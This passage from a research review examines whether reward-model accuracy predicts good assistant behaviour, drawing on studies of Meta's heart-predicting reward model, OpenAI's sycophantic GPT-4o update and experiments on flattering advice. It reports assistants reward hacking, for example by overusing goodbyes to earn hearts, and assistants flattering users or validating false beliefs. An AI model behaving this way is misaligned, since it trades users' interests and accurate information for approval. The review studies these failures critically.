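The differences between the policies were also small. The best had a rating of 1216 and the worst 1172, so on the site's scale the best would win about 56% of votes between the two. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the untrained model's 1178, though these differences were within the margin of error.

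### Correct choices for the wrong reasons

Some newer reward models, called generative reward models, write an assessment of the two responses before choosing one, so evaluators can check the reason for a choice as well as the choice. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One reply is sympathetic and uses bullet points, while the other is clinical and tells the user to practise more. A reward model that prefers the first reply because of its bullet points is counted as correct, but a policy trained on its choices may learn to write lists.

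Lai and colleagues compared two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than a percentage point on each of three benchmarks. They used each one to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests while the one trained with RRM-32B deteriorated. On HelpSteer3, a benchmark with written comments from human raters, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with a reason that did not match the reference explanation, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

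Lai and colleagues then defined a fidelity score, the share of all pairs on which a reward model makes the right choice for a matching reason. Across seven reward models, they correlated both this score and ordinary accuracy with the trained policies' average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and conversation.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|
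| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.947 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.924 |
| PPE human preference (the votes collected by Frick and colleagues) | 0.220 | 0.963 |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and also decided whether a reward model's reason matched them. On two of the benchmarks, it wrote the explanations after being shown which response was supposed to win. People can prefer a response for several good reasons, so a mismatch does not always mean that the reward model's reason was bad.

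A second experiment gives the idea better support. Lai and colleagues trained some reward models only to choose correctly and others to choose correctly for a matching reason. At 8 billion parameters, the two kinds were almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3 (72.9% and 73.1%), but the policies trained with them averaged 57.6 and 59.7. Most of the improvement over the untrained policy, which averaged 53.9, was on tests of open-ended conversation. Scores in mathematics and science fell slightly.

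### Individual users and counselling clients

Held-out accuracy predicts the assistant's scores less well when the right response depends on who is asking. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built *Personalized RewardBench* from 2,830 pairs in which both responses are good by ordinary standards but only one meets criteria specific to the user. They applied six reward models to a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with best-of-16 and with PPO. A larger language model then judged how well the responses met each user's criteria. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and this judgement was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Accuracy on two older personalised benchmarks had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14.

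These numbers do not support Ma and colleagues' claim that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. With only six reward models, a Spearman correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. Ma and colleagues do measure each reward model's accuracy precisely, because they use many test pairs, but this does not make up for the small number of reward models.

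The least accurate reward model, InternLM2-1.8B, averaged 54%, close to guessing, yet came second under both methods. InternLM2-20B averaged 66% but came last under both, and its PPO policy did worse than the untrained one. The PPO runs had no penalty for drifting from the starting policy, so over-optimisation may partly explain these results. Another possible reason is that a policy this small writes responses that vary widely in basic quality, while the benchmark holds basic quality roughly constant.

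Training a separate policy for every user would cost too much, so Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, studied a cheaper method called reward-guided decoding. The policy writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the method takes the policy's most likely next tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

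$$\ln \pi(v \mid x, \text{text so far}) + \lambda\, r(v \mid x, \text{text so far})$$

where $v$ is the candidate token, $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the personalised reward model's score and $\lambda$ sets how much that score counts.

This was checked in two stages. The first tested whether the combined score ranked users' preferred responses above the rejected ones. On a dataset of summaries, Kendall's tau between the reward model's accuracy and this ability was 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the size of the policy. The second stage used Pref-LaMP, a new dataset in which the prompt is the abstract of a research paper and the right answer is the title its author gave it. Generated titles were scored by their word overlap with the real one. Here tau was between −0.11 and −0.15, so the more accurate of two reward models gave worse titles slightly more often than not. With the largest policy, the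 best reward-guided methods all scored about 46 on word overlap, although their accuracies differed by up to 20 points. Putting a few relevant examples in the prompt, without a reward model, scored about 49.

The reward models' scores did not show this. A reward model with 85% accuracy scored the titles it had guided above the policy's ordinary titles 99.9% of the time.

This is strong evidence against using accuracy to choose a reward model for this kind of decoding, but weaker evidence about RLHF. Reward-guided decoding requires scoring unfinished text, while most of these reward models were trained on complete responses. The Pref-LaMP pairs may also be a poor test of personal taste. The rejected title comes from a similar paper by someone else, so a reward model can often pick the right title by matching it to the abstract. Two of the three most accurate reward models were not personalised.

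In counselling, a good reply also depends on earlier sessions. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 118 six-session cases of cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. The reward model sees a summary of the earlier sessions. The preferred reply is always the one in the original case. Language models wrote the rejected replies, with instructions to include subtle faults such as not listening to the client or judging them. On 200 of the pairs, three licensed practitioners picked the preferred reply 86%, 92% and 94% of the time.

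Zhou and colleagues report a positive correlation between reward models' scores on this benchmark and the quality of the counselling dialogue they select under best-of-N sampling. The cases come from textbooks, a professional association's website and a synthetic dataset, so the result does not depend on whether any real client recovered. The preferred and rejected replies come from different kinds of author, so a reward model might tell them apart partly by style.

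### Narrow ranges and small numbers

Much of the disagreement between these studies may be statistical. A correlation depends on how widely the reward models differ in accuracy, as well as on how much accuracy matters. Suppose the outcome rises in a straight line with accuracy, plus some random variation. If the correlation is $\rho$ in a varied group of reward models, then in a group whose accuracies have only a fraction $k$ of the spread, it is

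$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{\sqrt{1 - \rho^2 + k^2\rho^2}}$$

If the correlation is 0.87 in one group, it would be 0.51 in a group with a third of the spread and 0.33 in a group with a fifth of the spread, even though the underlying relationship is the same in all three.

The groups differ greatly in their range of accuracy. The 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues used for PPO scored between 6.1 and 72.6 on RewardBench 2, while the seven in *R-Align* scored between 72.9% and 76.3% on HelpSteer3. In so narrow a range, chance variation in the accuracies themselves also matters, because a score of 75% on a test with 1,865 items has a standard error of one percentage point.

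Benchmarks can also seem to contradict each other when the reward models being compared are close in quality, because benchmarks that agree about which models are bad can still disagree about which of the good ones is best. Across those 17 reward models, accuracy on the original RewardBench and on Chatbot Arena votes correlates at 0.94. Frick and colleagues found that the same two measures pointed in opposite directions, but they had picked nine reward models that were already near the top of RewardBench.

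Most of the studies also compare very few reward models, so their correlations are imprecise. With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.22 to 0.95. With seven, a correlation of 0.366 has an interval from about −0.53 to 0.88. A correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models has an interval from 0.82 to 0.91, but that interval is too narrow if many of them share base models and training data.

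In the smaller studies, the result can depend on a single reward model. The table shows the correlation between accuracy and outcome, recalculated from the published scores with one reward model left out.

| Experiment | Reward models | Correlation | Left out | Correlation without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues, PPO | 17 | 0.72 | One trained on reversed labels | 0.21 |
| Lai and colleagues, HelpSteer3 | 7 | 0.37 | RRM-32B | 0.81 |
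| Ma and colleagues, best-of-16 (Spearman) | 6 | 0.26 | InternLM2-1.8B | 0.70 |
| Ma and colleagues, PPO (Spearman) | 6 | 0.37 | InternLM2-1.8B | 0.90 |

These reward models belong in the analysis. RRM-32B produced the kind of failure that a developer most wants to foresee, and its accuracy did not indicate that this would happen. But accuracy predicted the outcome fairly well among the other six, so it would be unwise to conclude from *R-Align* that accuracy generally predicts little. The fidelity score still did better on those six, at 0.90.

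### What counted as success

The correlations tend to be higher when the accuracy test and the outcome measure the same thing. RewardBench 2 mostly rewards correct answers, and so do most of the tests that Malik and colleagues used for best-of-N. Frick and colleagues measured both accuracy and the outcome by people's votes. Accuracy at recognising verifiably correct answers predicted the outcome votes less well, since people do not always prefer the correct response. The test and the outcome differ in Pref-LaMP, where a reward model learns which of two titles an author chose, but the outcome is how many words a newly written title shares with the real one, so a good title in different words would score badly.

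These outcomes are scores on public tests, a simulated rater's score, a language model's judgement, overlap with an existing text, and further votes between two responses. None of them measures user welfare. The Chatbot Arena vote comes closest to a user's own experience, and Meta's comparison of reward scores with live users' reactions is a step closer to ordinary use, but both the votes and the reactions are immediate.

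A strong correlation in these experiments therefore supports only the claim that higher held-out accuracy leads to a better policy, as the researchers defined "better."

### Screening out poor reward models

Accuracy is most useful for rejecting reward models that have learned little or have learned the wrong thing. Three deliberately poor ones in the PPO experiment show this. The worst scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2, far below the 25 expected from guessing, and lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0. The next scored 22.1, close to guessing, and left the policy almost unchanged at 54.2. The third scored 41.4 and raised the policy to 56.4. The nine matched reward models with higher accuracy all raised it to about 60. Malik and colleagues therefore call high accuracy necessary but not sufficient for good results from RLHF.

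The prerequisite may have exceptions, since InternLM2-1.8B had an accuracy near 54%, yet the policy trained with it was the second best in its group. A developer could still reasonably discard a reward model that performs at chance on a test resembling the intended use. A cut-off from another benchmark would be hard to justify, because scores on different tests are not comparable.

Accuracy in individual subjects can also show where a reward model is weak. In the best-of-N experiment by Malik and colleagues, the mathematics section of RewardBench 2 predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well. Wen and colleagues also found a Spearman correlation of 0.61 between accuracy and success in mathematics under best-of-N. Under PPO the correlation fell to 0.15, possibly because training on one kind of prompt changes how the policy answers the others.

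Once the poor reward models are eliminated, a difference of a point or two in accuracy is weak grounds for choosing among the rest. Training the intended policy with a few of them and comparing the results is more informative, and it takes far less compute for three reward models than for a hundred.

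## How well reward scores predict the reactions of live users

The third link is between the trained assistant and its users. Once an assistant is in public use, its developer can count approval signals, which are immediate reactions such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a rating after a chat. The developer can also run an A/B test, which assigns users at random to different versions and compares the results. Researchers at Meta have published two comparisons between scores computed in advance and users' later behavior. OpenAI has described an A/B test whose results encouraged it to release a version of ChatGPT that it withdrew within days.

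### Predicting hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a response to attach a heart to it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model, a modified version of Llama 3 8B, to estimate the probability that a response would receive a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one, so the team over-sampled hearted responses until they made up 10% of a million training examples. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the response, and a label for heart or no heart.

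Nobody in this procedure compares two responses to the same prompt. A heart may reflect the response, something earlier in the conversation or the user's good mood, and the cause can't be identified from the data. To measure how much accuracy is lost without comparisons, Han and colleagues took a public set of preference pairs, kept one response from each pair at random and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single responses lost only about 3% in held-out accuracy compared with one trained on full pairs. In that experiment, though, annotators had judged every response. In live use, the responses without a heart include those people disliked and the many they liked but didn't react to.

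The heart model was tested on 5,000 conversations that took place after its training data ended. Given one response that received a heart and one that didn't, it scored the first higher 85% of the time. This isn't comparable to a held-out accuracy of 85%, because the two responses come from different conversations. Users often give a heart to end a chat warmly, so a reward model can do well on this test by recognising goodbyes, without being able to pick the better of two replies to the same message.

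A more demanding test is whether the scores predict what happens when a new version goes live. Han and colleagues ran ten past versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 prompts, averaged the reward model's scores for each version, and compared these averages with the changes in the rate of heart reactions recorded in A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, so the relationship is strong even at the lower end. The reward model had an advantage because it was trained to predict the same reaction on the same product. The published chart has no numbers on its axes, so readers can't tell how much the versions differed.

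Han and colleagues conclude that Meta could use the score to stop releases that would reduce how often users react with a heart. They would combine it with separate checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety, because the score alone mostly captures positive tone.

### Training an assistant to earn hearts

Meta had not trained any of the ten versions to earn hearts, so the correlation of 0.95 doesn't rule out over-optimisation. Han and colleagues therefore trained three versions of Llama 3 70B that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Two other reward models, fitted to expert annotators' judgements, scored helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in every version. Each version then answered at least a million prompts in an A/B test.

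| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average predicted score for hearts | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Live heart rate, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

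Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million responses to 1,097 with the moderate version and 1,280 with the aggressive one. The predicted scores had risen somewhat more, by 18% and 33%, but both predictions fall within the published margins of error for the increase in hearts (0.7% to 18.7% and 18.7% to 37.4%). The reward model therefore kept most of its predictive power under this amount of optimisation. The margins are probably too narrow, because they treat every prompt as independent even though one enthusiastic user can give many hearts. This matters most for the moderate version, whose gain was only just statistically significant.

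Han and colleagues describe the aggressive version's loss of helpfulness as 16%, but a percentage is hard to interpret because the zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary. The difference of 0.25 in score is more informative. It implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's response about 56% of the time, which is a real but modest loss. The 0.25 is itself an estimate from the same reward model that all three versions were trained to optimise.

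The most visible change was in tone. Responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, so the extra hearts are not evidence that responses became more accurate. It also tended to give proper refusals lower scores, because users rarely give hearts to refusals.

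In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, and the aggressive version also began to overuse phrases such as "bye, sending love!" In one conversation, the assistant said goodbye after each of several gibberish messages from the user. Both versions trained for hearts ended responses with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. Han and colleagues call the repeated goodbyes reward hacking, meaning that the policy raises its score through a surface feature that tends to accompany approval. They suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high.

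However, live users gave the aggressive version more hearts than the other two, and hearts were what the reward model was built to predict. A company that looked only at hearts would have released it, and a more accurate reward model for hearts would not have changed that decision. Its lower helpfulness and odd behaviour counted against it, but the researchers found these by other means.

### From hearts to return visits

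Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who give them tend to keep using the chatbot. They examined whether users' first-day reactions predicted activity between days 8 and 14, controlling for factors such as the number of first-day prompts. Users whose rate of giving hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active. The same difference in the thumbs-up rate was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the thumbs-down rate with 7% lower odds.

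These differences are modest. If 30% of users would otherwise have stayed, 8% higher odds raise that share to 31.6%. For a user who received ten responses on the first day, a difference of ten percentage points amounts to one extra heart.

The regression also compares users, not versions of the assistant. People who like a chatbot will give it more hearts and come back more often, whatever the hearts are for, so the regression doesn't show that a version that earns more hearts will keep more users. The A/B test could have addressed this directly, but Han and colleagues report only heart rates from it. They warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model than hearts, as can signals that depend little on any particular response.

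Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) addressed part of this harder problem, also at Meta, in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*. An A/B test of engagement on the assistant they studied takes seven days, and there are more candidate versions than test slots. They wanted to predict the test results before any user saw a candidate.

Their method has three stages. First, they trained a classifier on logged conversations to predict whether the user would start a new session within six hours of the last one ending. Next, they gave each candidate 4,832 fixed test cases, scored its responses with the classifier, and compared the average score with the current version's. Finally, they used a formula fitted to past A/B tests to convert the difference into a predicted change in engagement. The formula combines the classifier's score with three other facts known in advance, including whether the candidate's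 underlying model belongs to a higher, lower or equal capability tier.

Li and colleagues point out that such a prediction can fail for three reasons. A user's return within six hours may be a poor measure of the outcome the company cares about. The classifier may not respond to real differences between assistants, and high accuracy on held-out logged conversations does not rule this out. The test cases may not reproduce the differences that show up among live users.

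They then applied the formula unchanged to later experiments. Their main results cover 113 comparisons between a candidate and its control, from eight experiments. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of confident predictions that matched a significant live result with the share of significant live results that the method predicted. It also counts the confident predictions that got the direction of the effect wrong.

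| Comparisons | Number | F1, classifier alone | F1, full formula | Wrong direction, classifier alone | Wrong direction, full formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 113 | 34.3% | 81.1% | 31 | 0 |
| Same tier | 78 | 63.0% | 66.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Different tiers | 35 | 3.0% | 97.1% | 31 | 0 |

In earlier experiments, the classifier was right in 57 of its 64 confident predictions about models from different tiers. In the first batch after Li and colleagues fixed the formula, it made 22 such predictions, and each time it predicted a large rise in engagement but engagement fell. These predicted rises were far larger than almost all the earlier ones. The few earlier predictions in the upper range had also mostly been wrong, so the highest scores were the least reliable, as with best-of-N.

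This is a reason for caution about the 0.95 correlation for hearts, which also came from past versions. The correlation might not hold for a new version that differs from those ten in some unfamiliar way, although nothing published shows that this has happened.

The full formula avoided the failure mainly because it included the capability tier. The tier alone would have correctly predicted all 22 directions in the batch where the classifier got every one wrong. Within a tier, the formula's advantage over the classifier was 3.7 points, with a plausible range from 0 to 11, so it may not be an improvement. Most of the decisions the method is meant for compare options within a tier, such as two training checkpoints of one model or two sets of instructions for it. Li and colleagues computed every prediction before its experiment but decided to separate the tiers after seeing the results.

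Even moderate agreement was better than the alternatives achieved. On another set of 157 comparisons, Li and colleagues tested five other evaluators deployed in the same programme, a mix of model-based judges and rule-based checks. The best had an F1 score of 46.7%, compared with 72.4% for a calibrated version of the engagement score.

Li and colleagues also state that engagement is not user welfare, since someone may return within six hours because the first answer didn't work. They would use the prediction to decide which candidates to test first, but never to justify a launch.

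### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known failure of this kind was an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained and approved the update. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the response. For this update, the company added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data.

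Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, had experienced staff talk to the model, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test that tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between responses shown side by side, and patterns of use. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the staff who tested it said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it on the basis of the automated evaluations and the A/B test. None of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

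*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had compared several candidates and chosen one, known internally as HH, that stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user.

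OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users immediately complained about absurd flattery. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the model said it had potential. According to OpenAI, the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday started restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

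The restored version was also too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the last couple of updates, including that one, as "too sycophant-y". OpenAI kept it because it didn't want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding.

The episode shows that a developer can regret releasing a version that did well on automated evaluations, immediate reactions and return visits. It is weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI initially assessed that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Both explanations are plausible, but OpenAI has not published a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs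 signal, and its account does not include how accurately any reward model predicted thumbs.

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may reward flattery. According to the AI newsletter Interconnects, sycophancy is most likely when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answer. Someone who wrote a business plan has a stake in hearing it praised, unlike a contractor who reads it.

The evidence that the update was bad for users is also indirect. The people who complained in public were not a random sample, and the randomly chosen users in the A/B test had liked the model. OpenAI judged the update against its own published principles, which discourage sycophancy, and reported no measurements of how the update's users fared afterwards. The episode didn't test whether those principles are a better guide to welfare than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, though they may well be.

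### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and it promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. A longer view might not have been enough, since HH had also done well on daily return visits. In a fuller account a few days later, OpenAI promised to change its approval process by adding tests for sycophancy, treating problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch even when A/B results looked good, and giving more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would consider an early trial phase for volunteers.

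In August 2025, OpenAI reported progress on the first promise in its *GPT-5 System Card*. The company had scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the score fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The test conversations therefore predicted live behaviour well. These measurements cover what the assistant wrote, not how users reacted, and their accuracy depends on the grader. If OpenAI used the same grader for training and measurement, some of the drop could reflect subtler flattery that the grader missed.

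In October 2025 OpenAI added further evaluation sets, including one on emotional reliance, so the tests that had been missing now exist. We can't tell from this whether OpenAI would hold back a version that failed them but delighted users, which was the decision it got wrong in April.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says that it has changed how it uses feedback and is improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It adds that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. But it still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly because, it says, people come back to useful things. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

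When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, about 0.1% of ChatGPT users, or roughly 100,000 people according to Fortune (2026), still chose it every day. Many protested, partly because they found the newer model cold. Their attachment had lasted for months, but it was a preference, not a measure of their welfare.

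## What user approval rewards besides benefit

Held-out accuracy measures how well a reward model matches its labels. Whether a good match helps users depends on how often the labels favour the response that would leave the user better off.

An illustrative calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a label favours the better response for the user's welfare with probability $q$, and the reward model matches the label with probability $a$. If the two kinds of error are independent, the reward model agrees with welfare with probability

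$$aq + (1-a)(1-q)$$

The first term covers pairs where the label is right and the reward model agrees with it. The second covers pairs where the label is wrong and the reward model disagrees with it, so it scores the better response higher by accident.

| Label matches welfare ($q$) | $a$ = 0.8 | $a$ = 0.9 | $a$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
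| 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

When $q$ is 0.6, raising accuracy from 0.8 to 0.9 increases agreement with welfare by only two percentage points. A more accurate reward model is worse for users if $q$ is below 0.5.

The independence assumption is strong. Suppose labels match welfare 70% of the time because individual raters make random mistakes. A reward model fitted to many such labels can average out the mistakes and favour the better response every time. Its held-out accuracy would then be 70%, but it would agree with welfare 100% of the time, rather than the 58% the formula gives. Random mistakes are therefore fairly harmless if there is enough data. Mistakes that raters share are worse, because the reward model learns them and its held-out accuracy rises as a result.

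The value of $q$ also varies between conversations. A user can run a program before rating it, but usually can't check an answer about who was right in a quarrel. Labels could therefore match welfare well on average and still favor the worse answer in personal advice.

### Approval of potentially disempowering conversations

The largest study of live approval in such cases is by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a collaboration between Anthropic and outside researchers. They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs about it are inaccurate, or the person's value judgements or actions don't reflect their own values. An assistant can contribute in three ways:

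- Reality distortion: the assistant confirms a false or unfounded belief, for instance that technical glitches prove someone is spying on the user.
- Value judgement distortion: the user hands moral verdicts over to the assistant, such as whether a partner is "toxic".
- Action distortion: the assistant makes personal decisions for the user, or writes intimate messages that the user sends unchanged.

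A transcript seldom shows what a person really values, so the study mostly measures the potential for each distortion. Claude Opus 4.5 rated this potential from none to severe in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential was rare, and the most common kind, for reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

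Sharma and colleagues applied the same ratings to 563,612 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of them. The share was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion.

The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually affected the user. Approval was above the baseline where users had evidently adopted a false belief, and well below it where they had acted or made judgments against their own values. Some users in the wider study had sent a message the assistant drafted and then written things like "it wasn't me". The signs included expressions of regret, so the low approval in those conversations follows partly from the definition. Still, the contrast would make sense if people mark an answer down after seeing it go wrong,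 since those who still hold a false belief have not seen this. Feedback collected after users know the consequences might therefore be quite different.

These data are observational. Users chose which conversations to rate, each rating applies to a whole conversation, and no one saw an alternative reply. The subject of the conversation doesn't seem to explain the result, since Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across domains. Timing may explain some of it, because monthly approval rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and conversations with disempowerment potential became more common over the same period. Comparing these conversations with a single baseline for all months therefore overstates their relative approval by up to about four percentage points.

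### What a standard reward model selects

A reward model does not necessarily share this tendency, especially if its developers trained it on more than thumbs ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations, each ending with a user message that invited a disempowering reply, such as a plea to be told what to do. The researchers kept the 360 most likely to draw such a reply, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 responses to each, and applied best-of-N selection using the reward model. Opus judged which responses were disempowering.

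Selecting harder on the reward model's score barely changed the rate of disempowering responses. The researchers showed that selection could have moved the rate further in either direction by simulating one reward model that always avoids disempowering responses and another that always chooses them. On these prompts, the real reward model's choices were close to unrelated to disempowerment, much like the row for $q$ = 0.5 in the table above, so a developer couldn't rely on it to reduce the problem.

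The test's prompts are synthetic and deliberately provocative, so the rates don't carry over to ordinary use. The grader also sometimes gave different verdicts to responses with no apparent difference between them. Such random errors would hide a real preference in the reward model.

The responses the grader called disempowering probably weren't all bad for the user, either. In one example, a user with a report due at five hasn't eaten by early afternoon, can't think straight and asks the assistant to decide what to do next. One reply tells the user to stop, eat something and then work for 45 minutes. The other also suggests eating first, but adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks which option sounds more doable. The grader counted the first as disempowering, and the reward model scored it much higher (0.838 against −0.139). The first reply would help many people in that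 state more. In another example, both replies tell a parent to keep the television off during a toddler's tantrum, and differ mainly in how firmly they say so.

Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone isn't a problem in itself, and that users' approval may reflect a lasting wish to defer. If so, users gave some of the extra thumbs-up ratings for useful, decisive help. That explanation is much less plausible for conversations in which the assistant confirmed a user's belief that intelligence agencies were stalking them.

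### Advice that takes the user's side

An experiment can separate people's approval of a reply from the kind of person who asks for it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Science*) reports three such experiments, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of the person's behaviour. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a model set up to be either sycophantic or not.

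The table gives the effect of the sycophantic version, in points on seven-point scales.

| Measure | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
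| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of the letters written after a non-sycophantic reply contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% of those written after a sycophantic one.

The study assigned replies at random, so the same change in the reply caused both the higher ratings and the lower willingness to make amends. A developer who used these ratings as labels would reward the replies that made people less inclined to apologise. In the second experiment, participants who believed an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who believed a person had, but it influenced them just as much. The study's senior author, Dan Jurafsky, told Stanford University (2026) that users are aware that models flatter. Yet participants often described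 the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair".

It is less clear what this shows about user welfare. The experiments measured intentions straight after reading or chatting, and didn't check whether anyone later apologised or was glad to have done so. They compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral version, because readers tended to take neutral replies as endorsement. In the live chats nobody established who had been at fault, so some people in the disapproving condition may have been talked into blaming themselves unfairly. An apology also benefits the other person at least as much as the one who makes it. Making up with a friend after behaving badly probably leaves someone better off, but apologising to a person who mistreats them may not.

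In these experiments, each person rated a single reply, whereas preference pairs require a choice between replies. In one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. They chose the sycophantic assistant 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

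Feeling understood may be a benefit in its own right, particularly on theories that identify welfare with how a person feels. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed posts and comments from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users found the constant praise irritating, and some tested the model by proposing bad ideas to see whether it would object. Others, who were isolated or dealing with trauma or mental illness, sought affirming replies and valued them as emotional support. Noshin and colleagues conclude that eliminating sycophancy may be a mistake. They studied only what people chose to write in public, so their evidence can't show whether the support helped or how many users felt the same way.

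### Agreement in preference datasets

If people reward agreement whether or not it is warranted, this tendency should be visible in the datasets that developers use to train reward models. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for it in Chatbot Arena votes, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Community Alignment. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. In Community Alignment, which was designed to capture differing values, annotators in five countries chose among four responses.

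A language model graded each response on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating what they had said. The preferred response was more often the more agreeable one, but by a small margin. In HH-RLHF, it was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment.

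Agreement is the right response to a true claim, but earlier work on sycophancy often did not account for this, so the grader also judged whether each claim was valid. Where users made valid factual claims, the gaps were 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena, so at least part of the preference for agreement is a preference for correct answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the common explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally like agreement.

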